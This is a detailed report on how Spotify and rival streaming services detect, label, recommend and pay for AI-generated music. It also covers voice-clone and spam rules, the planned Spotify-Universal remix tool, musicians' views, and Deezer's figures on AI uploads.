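Spotify accepts that people with song generators upload a lot of junk. But since September 2025 it has held that musicians may use whatever tools they like, and that the harm comes from people who deceive listeners or cheat the royalty system, with or without AI. Its policy post that month placed AI in a line of inventions that includes multitrack tape, synthesizers and Auto-Tune. Charlie Hellman, who runs Spotify's music side, made the same argument at a press briefing covered in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'*. He said each new technology had won over some artists and put off others, but "it was the artists that got to decide".

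The comparison to a synthesizer suits a producer who uses AI for one part of a recording. It fits generated music less well, because a synthesizer doesn't produce a song until somebody plays or programs it.

### Why Spotify won't sort songs into AI and not AI

Spotify's main reason for not labelling songs as AI is that many can't be clearly classified as AI or not. A songwriter might generate a drum part with a model and play everything else. Spotify calls this "a spectrum, not a binary". Sam Duboff, its head of marketing and policy for the music business, told the briefing that the company didn't want to force songs into a "false binary". He repeated the point in July 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI 'slop' tracks from its platform* (2026).

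That is a good argument against labelling the middle of the range, but it is weaker for songs where nobody played or sang anything. Labelling also doesn't have to be a two-way choice. TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) reports that record-industry bodies have announced a voluntary scheme with separate labels for wholly generated and AI-assisted songs.

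Spotify also seems able to identify tracks generated mainly from prompts. Duboff told the same briefing that tracks which appear to be of this kind get a "de minimis level of engagement", and nobody can measure their plays without first picking them out. Rough sorting is good enough for estimating total plays, but a wrong label on a single song could hurt a musician who made it by hand. Spotify's restraint is therefore easier to defend as caution about mistakes than as a claim that the categories don't exist.

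Spotify sees profiles differently, because a real person either is or isn't behind the name and face, however the songs were made. Duboff said of the Velvet Sundown, the invented band of 2025, that "the news cycle, the fan interest would have been really different" if AI Credits had existed then. That assumes the people behind the band would have filled in the credits, which is doubtful.

Duboff also believes that AI has only let spammers use their old tricks on a larger scale, TechSpot reports. If he is right, Spotify can catch generated spam with the same rules that catch other spam, without having to know whether AI made it. He expects much of the rest to find few listeners, because music that takes little effort "tends to be low quality".

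Gustav Söderström, now one of Spotify's two chief executives, also said in a 2025 interview that Spotify would host music that creators made with AI but wouldn't generate its own. According to MusicRadar's *It's cheap content, right?*, he thought other streaming services might generate their own at the expense of real musicians.

### The rules on impersonation and spam

The ban on unauthorised voice clones took effect as soon as Spotify announced it in September 2025. It also covers any other unauthorised vocal impersonation, so it depends on permission rather than technology. Universal welcomed the ban and asked platforms and distributors to do more, including penalising repeat infringers and checking names and likenesses.

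Spotify calls a song delivered to another musician's page a "content mismatch." The company promised to review reports of mismatches faster and to let artists report them before the release date. It was also testing ways for distributors to prevent them.

Artist Profile Protection, in beta since March 2026, lets musicians themselves vet music delivered under their names. According to TechRound, an artist who turns it on gets an email about each delivery and can approve or decline the release before it goes live. Only approved releases appear on the profile or count towards the artist's statistics and recommendations. If the artist does nothing, the release stays off the profile. This guards against impostors, but it also delays an artist's own single if they overlook the email. The tool covers deliveries from most providers and has no effect outside Spotify, so a declined song can still come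 out on other services, where the musician has to pursue it through a label or distributor.

The spam filter looks for suspicious behaviour by uploaders, which Spotify says includes mass uploads, duplicates, tricks to catch people's searches and artificially short tracks. At the briefing, the company described the same recording being uploaded under new titles or names, and tracks that run just past the 30 seconds needed for a paid play. The filter tags the tracks and uploaders it catches, and Spotify then stops recommending them. Spotify introduced the filter slowly to avoid penalising the wrong people. Houghton says the company also uses skip rates and listener reports to decide which tracks to keep out of recommendations.

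None of this requires Spotify to establish whether AI made a track, but reports have often blurred the difference between spam and AI-generated music. Spotify deleted 75 million tracks that TechSpot described as AI-generated. Spotify called them "spammy" and didn't say how many involved AI. It deleted them in the year before the filter started, so the deletions weren't a result of the filter.

Spotify said the filter would help keep royalties from spammers. It should work against spammers who depend on recommendations to find listeners, but Spotify has to catch bot plays by other means.

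### Credits for songs, and a check mark for people

Spotify backs a disclosure standard for musicians who want to explain how they used AI. The standard was developed through DDEX (Digital Data Exchange), an industry body that sets the formats labels and distributors use to send song information to streaming services. It lets musicians record AI use separately for vocals, instruments and post-production, so a singer with a generated backing track can disclose that without having the whole song marked as AI.

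Spotify displays this information as AI Credits among the song details in its mobile app. In September 2025, it named 19 partners, including DistroKid, CD Baby and Believe. The three major record companies weren't on the list, though Music Business Worldwide understood that Spotify was talking to them and that they broadly supported the plan. Not every distributor offers the credits yet, and Spotify advises musicians on its help page to check with theirs.

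Spotify promised not to rank tracks lower for disclosed AI use. This makes sense if the aim is to encourage honesty, since a penalty would mostly fall on people who told the truth.

Spotify also uses a badge, Verified by Spotify, to mark profiles it believes are genuine. According to That Eric Alper's *Spotify Launches Verified by Spotify Badge to Help Listeners Identify Real Artists*, an artist needs steady listener activity over time, a clean record under Spotify's rules, and signs of a real career on and off the service, such as concert dates, merchandise and linked social accounts. Human reviewers support the process. By August 2026 Spotify had verified hundreds of thousands of profiles, most from independent artists, and said they represented more than 99% of the artists its listeners actively search for.

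A missing check mark is poor evidence that an artist is fake. A teenager with two songs and no concerts is a real artist but may not yet meet the conditions for the mark. Musicians who use AI can keep the mark if they present themselves honestly.

One condition fits poorly with Spotify's reasoning about songs. According to The Star, a profile that mainly represents AI-generated music isn't eligible, even if a real person runs it. To apply that rule, somebody at Spotify has to judge how the music was made. The word "mainly" allows for degrees of AI use, but Spotify still has to decide how much makes a profile ineligible.

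Two other features give background information and carry no penalty. SongDNA shows the people who contributed to a track. Artist Details uses Spotify's own data to summarize an artist's milestones, releases and tours. A listener who suspects an artist is fake could look there for a touring history, though many real musicians don't have one.

### How a profile gets the AI Persona badge

Since 11 August, artists have been able to declare an AI Persona themselves in Spotify for Artists, the site where they manage their profiles. Once they turn the setting on, they can't remove the badge without contacting Spotify. The company's help page suggests making the declaration if the identity on the profile isn't based on a real person, and it counts the profile picture, header picture and album artwork as part of that identity.

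Besides relying on declarations, Spotify has reviewers check names and images for what appears to be an AI-made, photorealistic human. The check is limited to photorealism because the company is concerned with deception, and hardly anyone mistakes a cartoon for a real singer.

The reviewers began with artists whose audience exceeds a certain size. Spotify doesn't give the number but says the threshold covers the vast majority of the profiles people visit. Its other reason for the threshold is that having fewer profiles to review lets it review each one thoroughly. A persona with few listeners can therefore go without a badge until it becomes popular, when it could mislead more people.

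If Spotify applies the badge itself, the badge reads "Likely AI Persona" and Spotify notifies the artist through Spotify for Artists. The artist can confirm it, which changes the badge to "AI Persona", or appeal. If the artist does neither, the "Likely" badge stays. Spotify makes the final decision on appeals, and it may review the profile again if the artist later changes the name, picture or biography. In August, Spotify also promised that listeners would be able to report suspected AI personas in the following months.

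The badge appears beside the artist's name on the profile, in mobile search results and next to tracks in playlists. Tapping it shows whether the artist provided the information or Spotify determined it.

Spotify also stops recommending artists with the badge, except to their followers and other listeners who have shown deliberate interest. It reasons that artists may present themselves as they please, but that its own programming is for "authentic artists building careers in music". So a composer who writes every note but releases the music under an AI-generated persona loses recommendations, while a real person who releases AI-generated songs may keep them.

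Spotify hoped that artists would declare AI personas as readily as they had been submitting AI Credits. That looks optimistic, because a musician loses nothing by crediting AI drums but loses recommendations by declaring an AI persona. In return, Spotify only removes the word "Likely" from the badge. An artist who waits to see whether Spotify notices the persona loses no more than one who declares it.

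### The covers and remixes tool

Spotify is also preparing to sell listeners an AI music tool. On an earnings call in February 2026, Söderström divided AI music into "net new" songs, made from scratch, and "derivatives" of existing ones, such as covers and remixes. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify eyes AI 'derivatives' as new revenue stream for artists* (2026), he said the technology for derivatives was ready and licensing was the barrier. Music In Africa's *Spotify explores AI music interaction amid licensing challenges* quotes him as saying that "the absence of a rights framework" had kept AI mostly to new songs.

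A recording usually involves two copyrights, one in the song, which a publisher manages, and one in the recording, which a label normally controls. On 21 May Spotify and Universal announced agreements covering both. Spotify Premium subscribers will be able to pay extra for a generative AI tool that makes covers and remixes of existing songs. All Spotify users will be able to play the results, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal* (2026).

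That gives the remixes a potential audience of 777 million people. Universal had been more restrictive in October 2025, when it settled its lawsuit against Udio and the two companies agreed to build a licensed service. Universal backed a "walled garden" for that service, in which users can't download what they make or distribute it elsewhere.

Reports disagreed about how artists would give their consent. The Verge Today's *Spotify umg ai covers remix* (2026) described an opt-out system, which would mean that Spotify includes every artist who doesn't object. Engadget's *Spotify and Universal are building an AI tool for covers and remixes* (2026) and Music Business Worldwide described an opt-in system. Spotify's original announcement uses neither term, but it supports the opt-in version. It describes the tool as "grounded in consent, credit, and compensation" for those who take part, and an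 artist who merely doesn't object hasn't consented in any ordinary sense. It also says the tool would use songs from "participating artists and songwriters".

Spotify's later licences almost certainly let artists and songwriters choose whether to take part. On 4 August Spotify signed with Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels and distributors that make up 15% of the recorded-music market. Spotify said the agreement gave artists on those labels "the option to participate". On 13 August it signed a licence with Kobalt, the largest independent music publisher, which it also described as covering participating songwriters.

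The clearest terms came on 20 October with Believe, which owns TuneCore. According to Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify's AI Remix Tool* (2026), artists and labels first say whether they want to hear about AI programmes, and those who do then choose separately whether to opt into Spotify's tool.

The need for artists' consent may limit the catalogue for Spotify's AI covers and remixes tool. The most recent account, Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026), relays a Financial Times report of 30 October. Artists can decide for themselves even if their label has signed, and one person familiar with the plans said that today's stars had been harder to recruit than some veteran acts. Spotify was still negotiating with Sony and Warner. Söderström had told analysts in August that the company could launch without all the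 major labels and didn't expect to have every artist.

The Financial Times's sources expected a launch in the first quarter of 2027, perhaps with an unveiling around the Grammy Awards in February, and a price of $4 to $5 a month on top of the normal subscription. They said neither the date nor the price was final. A subscriber might turn a folk song into a dance track, or make it sound as though a different artist is covering it. For the second use, Spotify's impersonation rule would also require permission from the artist whose voice the tool imitates.

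### Why Spotify offers it as an alternative to slop

Spotify argues that people will make AI versions of famous songs anyway, so it is better for them to do it where the musicians get paid. Alex Norström, the other chief executive, told the Financial Times that there were "a lot of rogue attempts at this" and that he wanted Spotify to be the legal and controlled option (PC Gamer, *'There's a lot of rogue attempts at this'*). *Better than AI slop and piracy* (Lahiri, 2026) describes him defending the tool as an improvement on both. Spotify had already promised to build AI products through "upfront agreements, not by asking for forgiveness later", which ARY News, in *Spotify and UMG launch AI music cover and remix tool for fans*, took as a criticism of companies like Suno.

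This argument has some merit. Hypebot points out that fan-made versions already circulate widely online, often without payment to the original creators. Under Spotify's plan, royalties from a remix would go to the artists behind the original, each remix would link back to it, and Spotify's charts would credit the plays to the original track.

Those same terms limit the tool's effect on slop. Someone who uploads 1,000 generated songs to collect royalties won't pay $5 a month to earn them for somebody else. The tool could draw hobbyists away from unlicensed remixes, but it gives spammers no reason to stop.

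Musicians who stay out may also be affected. Söderström told an investor conference in September that a fan's remix "actually increases the share of the streaming pool that you get", and recommended the tool to artists from the 1980s and 1990s as a new source of income. If the pool stays the same size, a larger share for them means a smaller one for others. If remixes added one per cent to all plays, a non-participant's song that had earned $200 would earn $198, the same loss as in the earlier example of bot plays.

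Remixes, however, bring in new money. Spotify had 300 million subscribers in August 2026. If one in a hundred bought the add-on at $4 to $5 a month, it would bring in $12 million to $15 million a month. Spotify paid out about 70% of its revenue in 2025, and at that rate rights holders would receive $8.4 million to $10.5 million. One per cent of Spotify's monthly payout in 2024 was about $8.3 million, so on these assumptions the new money would roughly cover a one per cent increase in plays, provided it all went into the common pool. If Spotify instead reserved it for the participating artists while their remixes also drew on the pool, everyone else would earn less. Spotify hasn't disclosed the royalty split, and nobody yet knows how many people will buy the add-on.

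Critics also object to what AI would do to existing songs. Kołodziej mocked talk of consent and credit, writing that a songwriter could take comfort that "the machine taking apart his song will be very polite about it". Engadget expected "slopified versions" of real songs. Norström told investors that the system could turn "one song into 10,000 songs", according to Windows Report's *Spotify Boss Defends AI Music, says "Controlled" Measures Beat "AI Slop"*. This weakened his case, because Spotify's own policy post had counted mass uploads and duplicates as spam.

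Spotify can answer that permission makes the difference, and it has been consistent on that point. The remix tool extends the principle of the impersonation rule to whole songs. But the original artist's permission doesn't make a remix good, and it doesn't help a listener who never wanted to hear 10,000 versions.

Complete Music Update concluded more broadly from the February earnings call that Spotify doesn't necessarily see a flood of AI music as a problem, because the more music there is, the more people need a service to find the right songs for them. This would give the company a reason to tolerate the flood even if generated songs cost it as much per play as any others. Spotify also has a reason to resist it, since subscribers who keep hearing junk may leave.

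Spotify therefore has a potential conflict of interest, because it decides which AI-made tracks count as slop and which songs to recommend, and it will soon earn a monthly fee from people who make AI remixes. It could favour the remixes to make the add-on more attractive, or hold them to the standards it applies to everyone else's uploads. Spotify and Universal promised "new ways to drive discovery" in their announcement, but didn't explain whether Spotify would recommend the remixes to listeners who hadn't asked for them.

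## The case for stricter limits, and the case of musicians who use AI

Spotify judges AI-generated music mainly by whether the uploader spams the service, impersonates somebody or hides behind an AI-made face. Several competitors judge the recording itself. If AI made all of it, they may label it, leave it out of recommendations, pay nothing for it or refuse to carry it. Some musicians want every service to be at least that strict. People who make songs with AI and regard themselves as artists complain that Spotify is already too strict, since its badge causes some of them to lose their recommendations.

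### What other services do

Deezer began detecting generated music in January 2025. Song generators leave traces in the audio that people usually can't hear. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), its software detects these traces and can identify which model made the song. Deezer labels these songs and keeps them out of automatic recommendations and editors' playlists. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported that Deezer had excluded more than 42 million tracks by August 2026.

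In July, Deezer announced that it would also delete AI-generated tracks that people use for fraud or that nobody has played for six months. By the end of the year, it plans to let users hide AI-generated tracks, albums and the artists behind them from their search results.

Deezer still pays royalties on generated songs. It withholds them only for fraudulent plays, whether the song is generated or human-made. In October it described demonetising generated music more broadly as a possible step that needed "careful consideration".

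Tidal, a smaller service owned by the payments company Block, made nearly the opposite choice. Under its *AI Policy*, Tidal labels recordings made entirely by AI and pays no royalties on them, even if every listener is real. It still recommends them unless the listener turns them off in the settings. The label arrived on 15 July 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* gives 29 June, when Tidal published the policy, as the date royalties ended, but Tidal gave 15 July in an email quoted in 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won't Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*.

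| Service | Detects | Labels | Recommends | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Yes, since January 2025 | Yes, since June 2025 | No, since 2025 | Yes, except for fraudulent plays (October 2026) |
| Tidal | Yes, with an outside partner (July 2026) | Yes, since 15 July 2026 | Yes, unless the listener opts out (2026) | No, since June or July 2026 |
| Apple Music | Yes, since March 2026 | Suppliers must declare AI use (August 2026); visible label due later in 2026 | No exclusion reported | Yes, according to Zinstrel (2026) |
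| Bandcamp | Relies on user reports (January 2026) | Bans it instead | Bans it instead | Bans it instead |
| Spotify | Uses outside detectors as one signal (October 2026) | Badge for AI Personas, voluntary credits for songs | Not AI Personas, slop or spam, with exceptions for followers of a persona | Yes, for legitimate plays (October 2026) |

Whether Tidal's refusal to pay for generated songs helps human musicians depends on what happens to the money. In the earlier example of a $100 million royalty pool and 25 billion plays, suppose generated songs get one per cent of the plays. If the service leaves those plays out of the count, a human-made song with 50,000 plays earns $202 instead of $200. If the service counts them but doesn't pay for them, the song still earns $200 and the service keeps $1 million. The service would then have a reason to recommend generated songs, because it would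 pay no royalties on them. Tidal says it wants royalties to go to works by people, which suggests the first method, but it doesn't explain the calculation in its policy. Deezer uses the first method for fraudulent plays.

Apple's approach is stricter than it first appeared. In March, it launched tags that labels and distributors use to declare their use of AI. Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags* contrasted this scheme with Deezer's independent detection. But in an October court filing, summarised in PayAuthors' *Apple asks a court to quash Suno's deposition subpoena* (2026), Apple says it also deployed a detector that month.

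The tags were optional until 20 August, when Apple emailed its suppliers that they must declare any content in which AI made "a material portion". The rule covers compositions, artwork and videos as well as recordings (Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*). Listeners will see a "Made With AI" label later in the year. *Apple Music will soon get visible labels for AI-generated content* (Mendes, 2026) presents the email as further detail on the March requirements, but *À son tour, Apple Music durcit le ton sur les morceaux générés* (Belfiore, 2026) stresses that Apple now has a way to check what suppliers declare.

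A "material portion" could include a generated backing track under a human singer, and Deezer and Tidal would take no action against such a song. But the phrase is vague. Complete Music Update's *Apple Music to start labelling tracks ‘Made With AI’* (2026) quotes Apple's similar wording, "materially generated using AI", and adds "whatever that means".

Houghton writes that Apple and Amazon Music also demand legal proof of consent for the training data behind a song. If Apple has such a rule, it isn't keeping Suno's songs out. Apple found Suno-made tracks on its service and gave a list of them to the record labels and Suno.

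Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, has the simplest rule. On 13 January 2026 it banned music made "wholly" or in "substantial part" by AI, as MusicRadar's *Musicians are more than mere producers of sound* reports. Bandcamp defends the ban by describing music as a human connection, not by citing the need to protect a royalty pool. It says it wants to protect its community of "real people making incredible music", according to Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform*.

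Bandcamp's ban allows musicians to use AI for a small part of their work, but somebody has to decide what counts as a "substantial part". The law firm CMS notes that Bandcamp appears to rely on users' reports and manual review, which is a weak basis for a ban if people can't hear the difference between AI-generated and human-made music. A false report could also threaten a human musician's livelihood.

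Some other specialist services have chosen to label AI-generated music rather than ban it. Qobuz, which sells high-quality audio, announced in February 2026 that it would detect and tag AI-generated tracks and remove those involved in impersonation or fake plays. Traxsource, a download shop used by DJs, labels "AI-assisted" tracks without removing them. In *The AI policy and Labeling*, Traxsource promises a way to contest a label and concedes that detection is "an imperfect science".

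Spotify has moved some way towards these services. Paul (2026), in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*, reports that Spotify's recommendation filter now draws on "multiple third-party AI detection tools", together with upload patterns and listeners' behaviour. Spotify therefore tries to find out whether AI made a song, but it doesn't tell listeners the result or base its filtering on that alone.

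### What musicians want

The British folk singer Ormella released a live recording from her living room in January 2026 because she wanted to do "something ungenerated". A few days later, an AI-generated song appeared on her Spotify profile, and fans wrote to ask whether it was really her. Chow (2026) describes in *AI Slop Is Flooding Streaming*, a report for Time magazine, how the distributor system let a stranger upload the song to her page and alert her most devoted listeners to it.

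The song had about a thousand plays on its first day, worth a few dollars. Ormella found the same song on another singer's pages under different titles and covers, so the uploader was probably trying to collect small sums from many artists' fans. She welcomed the tool Spotify introduced in March for approving releases, but it doesn't protect her on other services. She also complains that generated songs take human artists' places on popular playlists and that listeners can't tell what they are hearing, and the tool addresses neither problem. She would prefer AI music to be "penalized rather than uplifted".

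In February, the British singer-songwriter Benedict Cork posted part of an unfinished song on TikTok, where it passed 100,000 plays. Someone fed the clip to a song generator and released a complete version under another name, with a second verse and a bridge that Cork hadn't written. He grudgingly admired some of the new lyrics. It took a few days to get the copy removed. Cork says he uses AI in his daily life and thinks the technology is amazing, but he wants to keep artistry "in a sacred space".

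These complaints call for somewhat different remedies. Better checks on who may upload to a profile would have protected Ormella's page but would not have helped Cork, whose imitator used a separate name. A detector could have labelled both songs, but it wouldn't have shown Apple or Spotify that one of the songs copied Cork's tune.

Another argument for limiting generated music is economic, and it applies even when nobody is impersonated. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a policy paper from Duke University, argues that a model produces a song almost instantly while a person may need days or weeks, and concludes that human artists can't keep up. The difference in speed matters most where listeners will accept any competent song, as on a playlist for studying. It matters less to artists whose fans want their music in particular, though Ormella's case shows that such artists have other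 worries.

Subvert, a music cooperative, prohibits AI-generated music. It argues in its *AI Policy* that the leading generators trained on millions of artists' work without consent, and that using them devalues those artists' labour. It also wants listeners to trust that an artist made the music they find on Subvert. The objection to training would apply to a beautiful, honestly labelled song as much as to spam, but it would be much weaker if the generator had trained only on music whose owners had agreed and been paid.

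Licences don't necessarily satisfy musicians either. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, the union for instrumentalists, sued Universal and Warner over money from their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). Yet record companies present their campaign against unlicensed AI, which led to these settlements, as a defence of artists.

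### The labels' search for numbers

Universal and Sony also want DistroKid's data on AI-generated songs for their case against Suno. Nehrkorn (2026), in *Universal und Sony wollen DistroKid zur Herausgabe von KI-Daten zwingen*, describes their October motion against DistroKid as an attempt to compel disclosure of that data, though Hypebot's headline called it a suit.

Apple has already supplied much of the same kind of evidence. It said in its October filing that it had answered six subpoenas from the labels and Suno over more than a year. It has handed over sworn statements about its detector and a spreadsheet of tracks it identified as Suno's, with play counts for each. PayAuthors reports that Suno also wanted an Apple witness to testify about matters including streaming fraud and whether Apple Music could survive without a major label's catalogue. Apple asked the court to block or limit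 that testimony. It kept its sworn statements out of the public record, so musicians and listeners can't see them.

DistroKid's records would cover the many services it supplies and the royalties it collects from them, while Apple's cover only its own service. Even a complete set of figures would need careful reading. A large number of flagged uploads would be evidence of a flood, but large royalties would be better evidence of harm, because a song that nobody plays doesn't reduce anyone else's royalties. The labels also have an interest in high figures, and Suno in low ones.

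Record companies are pressuring distributors in other ways. Universal settled an earlier case against Believe and TuneCore before it sued DistroKid. In September 2026 IFPI, the record industry's international body, launched its Streaming Integrity Initiative, which Universal, Sony and the distributors CD Baby and Symphonic joined. Houghton points out that DistroKid was not listed as a participant, although it belongs to another anti-fraud group, the Music Fights Fraud Alliance. He expects distributors to adopt identity checks and AI filters before songs go live, and independent artists to face more obstacles as a result.

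If they do, a distributor's filter could matter more than any streaming service's rules. Listeners can still find a song on Deezer and elsewhere after Deezer excludes it from recommendations, but a song that DistroKid refuses doesn't reach any service unless the musician finds another distributor. Tidal also says it will begin to enforce its expectation that distributors identify generated music before delivering it.

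### Legal duties to label

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to label generated songs. It requires companies that make generators to mark synthetic audio so that software can recognise it. People who use AI professionally must also disclose deepfakes, with lighter disclosure for evidently artistic works. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these rules from 2 August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed giving generators already on the market more time.

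The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles an existing person, object, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. A clone of Drake's voice easily fits that definition. The four invented men of the Velvet Sundown are a harder case, because they weren't copies of anyone. Neither duty applies to a streaming service that merely hosts a song somebody else generated, so the Act doesn't require Spotify to label it. The Act could make detection easier, provided that the marks survive editing and the services look for them.

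Chow reports that politicians in the United States and Britain hope to pass laws against "synthetic forgeries" of artists. Such laws would help a singer whose voice someone has cloned, but they wouldn't necessarily require a label on a generated song that imitates nobody.

### The people who make songs with AI

Telisha Jones is behind the fictional R&B singer Xania Monet. Chow counts Jones among aspiring songwriters who use AI to make musical avatars for themselves. Hot Press' *Spotify announces new policies embracing AI use in music* calls Monet a "fully AI-generated account". Both descriptions could be accurate, since the first is about Jones and the second is about what the public hears, but they suggest very different answers to whether Jones is an artist.

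By September 2025 Monet's songs had more than 17 million plays. Billboard estimated that they had earned the equivalent of more than €42,800 in less than two months. It also reported that the independent company Hallwood Media had signed Monet after a bidding war in which one label allegedly offered up to $3 million. This demand makes it hard to describe the songs as slop that nobody wanted, though it doesn't prove that they are good or that Jones wrote enough of them to deserve to be called an artist.

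Nick Arter, who releases songs as Nick Hustles, also makes music with AI and regards himself as an artist. According to Chow, some such musicians contend that AI is democratising music. Someone with words and a tune in mind but no voice, band or money for a studio can use a generator to finish a song. The Duke paper treats the speed of these tools as unfair competition, but that speed is what makes the work possible for such a songwriter. Critics can answer that cheap recording software had already opened music to amateurs, who now have to compete with songs that took a minute to make.

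Authorship is harder to judge. Someone making a song with AI may write lyrics, choose a style and reject dozens of versions, or may type one line and accept the first result, and the finished file doesn't show which. CMS finds that legal systems generally look for enough human involvement before treating someone as an author, but haven't settled how much is enough. The firm also suggests that AI may join pitch correction and the other automated tools musicians already use.

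Subvert opposes AI-generated music, but its definition of human-made music leaves room for argument. It calls music human-made when a person originated "the artistic choices that make a work what it is". A songwriter like Jones could claim to have made some of those choices. A singer could reply that phrasing, timing and tone of voice are also artistic choices, and that in a generated recording they come from the model.

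Many Suno users evidently don't think it does all the work. The newsletter Zinstrel, in *TIDAL Says Fully AI-Generated Music Won't Earn Royalties*, cites a Sonic Intelligence Academy report on AI creators whose music has charted. Most of them used Suno, but only 19% classified their work as fully AI. They have a financial reason to answer this way, since Tidal doesn't pay royalties on fully AI music. They may also sincerely count their lyrics and editing as human contributions.

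Tidal doesn't seem to consider who wrote the lyrics when it decides whether a song is AI-generated. Its rule covers recordings, and it takes no action over AI-written compositions. A person who sings words and a melody that a model wrote gets paid, while a person who writes both and has a model perform them may get nothing. The rule therefore protects performing much better than writing, although Tidal says its priority is to pay for works "produced, written, and performed by people". How Tidal applies the rule is somewhat unclear, because it told 404 Media that a song is wholly generated only when generative AI made every component of the track, and a songwriter might well call the lyrics a component.

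Musicians who use AI can also complain that services treat them unequally. Johan Röhr released music under invented names, and Spotify's editors put it on playlists. But under Spotify's rule, a songwriter who performs through a lifelike AI avatar loses recommendations, while someone who uploads equally synthetic songs under a real name can keep them. Tubefilter's *Spotify is cracking down on AI slop* (2026) interprets the rule as telling people who generate songs to build a personal brand first.

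Spotify responds that listeners feel deceived when a human-looking profile turns out to be AI. That is a good reason for the badge, but a weaker one for withholding recommendations from an artist who has openly declared an AI Persona, since listeners can already see the label. To justify withholding recommendations, Spotify has to rely on its separate aim of promoting "authentic artists", and a songwriter behind an avatar may consider herself one.

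### The tool or the uploader's conduct

Much of the harm that musicians describe came from people's misconduct. One imitator took Cork's song, and another used Ormella's name. In March 2026 a man in North Carolina pleaded guilty to fraud after he generated hundreds of thousands of songs and used bots to play them billions of times, collecting more than $8 million in royalties. Using the bots would have been fraud even if he had written every song himself. Universal insists that its suit against DistroKid isn't about clearly labelled AI music.

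Those who want stricter limits can reply that a service can't investigate the motives behind tens of thousands of uploads a day, but it can run a detector on all of them. If most generated songs are uploaded for fraud, excluding them catches most of the fraudsters. Deezer argues similarly, saying that most generated music is uploaded for fraud and that up to 85% of the plays such songs received in 2025 were fraudulent.

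That percentage is partly a result of Deezer's own rules, though. Bots play a song whether or not Deezer recommends it, but human listeners mostly don't find songs that nobody recommends to them. Suppose generated songs get 85 fraudulent plays and 15 genuine ones. If recommendations brought in another 85 genuine plays, the fraudulent share would fall from 85% to 46% with the same amount of fraud. The figure also doesn't show what share of the people who upload generated songs are cheating, because it counts plays, and one person with a large bot operation can outweigh hundreds of hobbyists.

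In the Associated Press' *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud*, Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said that using AI is fine as long as there is an artist behind the music. But Deezer's software looks for traces of AI in the audio, which can't show whether an artist chose the words. Deezer therefore excludes generated recordings from recommendations whether they come from an honest songwriter or a fraudster, but it withholds royalties only after it has found manipulation.

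Deezer's deletion rule also treats generated songs differently from human-made ones. Deezer can delete a generated song that nobody has played for six months, even though its maker did nothing wrong, and it hasn't announced the same penalty for human-made songs. The loss is small if nobody was listening, but an amateur who recorded an unpopular song with a guitar gets to keep it online.

A rule based on whether AI was used also needs a cut-off, which people can work around. Tidal acts only on recordings made entirely by AI, because detection is limited and risks false positives. It concedes that a track that is "99% AI-generated" may go unlabelled. At 0.4 cents a play, a million plays would earn that track $4,000 and a wholly generated one nothing, so uploaders have an incentive to add a small human-played part.

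Tidal accepts appeals, but its instructions are for people who "did not use AI to create the recording". That excludes a singer who used an AI-generated drum part and whose song Tidal wrongly marked as wholly AI-generated. Tidal could fix this by accepting appeals from anyone who can show a human contribution, such as a separate recording of the vocal.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if detectors made no mistakes and every uploader behaved honestly. Subvert's complaint about training is about whether the maker of the tool had permission, which doesn't depend on how the song sounds or what the uploader does. Spotify's planned remix tool will depend on such permission. Tidal acknowledges a debate over whether songs from "fairly and properly licensed" models should earn royalties, but for now it treats them like any others. A service that paid only for output from licensed models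 would answer the training complaint and leave AI musicians a way to get paid, but it wouldn't help a singer who doesn't want to compete with machines.

Tidal plans to extend its rules to "substantially" generated recordings as detection improves. That would close the tambourine loophole, but it would also cover many creators who don't consider their work fully AI. Tidal would have to tell them how much of a song a person must make before Tidal will pay for it.

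## How much generated music is on Spotify, and how much of it is heard

Whether Spotify needs rules as strict as Tidal's depends partly on how many generated songs it carries and whether people play them. Spotify publishes neither figure. Generated songs made up about 5% of its whole catalogue in late 2025, and their share of plays there in early 2026 was probably below 1%. To show how much generated music was being uploaded, Stereogum's August coverage of the badge cited Deezer's estimate that AI had made 44% of newly uploaded songs. That estimate seems sound, but it covers only new uploads to Deezer.

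### New songs arriving at Deezer

Deezer publishes results from its AI-music detector every few months. Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) gives the first three shares in the table below. Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* covers the following winter and spring, and Deezer published the June 2026 figures in July. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the number of all other tracks per day.

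| Date | Generated tracks a day | Share of new tracks | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% at peak | About 90,000 |

Generated uploads to Deezer rose ninefold in a year and a half, while the number of other tracks hardly changed. Human musicians are evidently still releasing music, but about as many generated songs are now uploaded alongside it. Deezer's figures are rounded, so the dip in September 2025 may only reflect rounding. Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* (2025) calculated a total of about 107,000 tracks a day for that month and found it close to the data company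 Luminate's industry-wide count of 99,000.

The growth may have paused. In October 2026, Wendel still reported nearly 90,000 generated tracks a day for Deezer. Their share exceeded 50% only on peak days, so it may be a little under half on an ordinary day.

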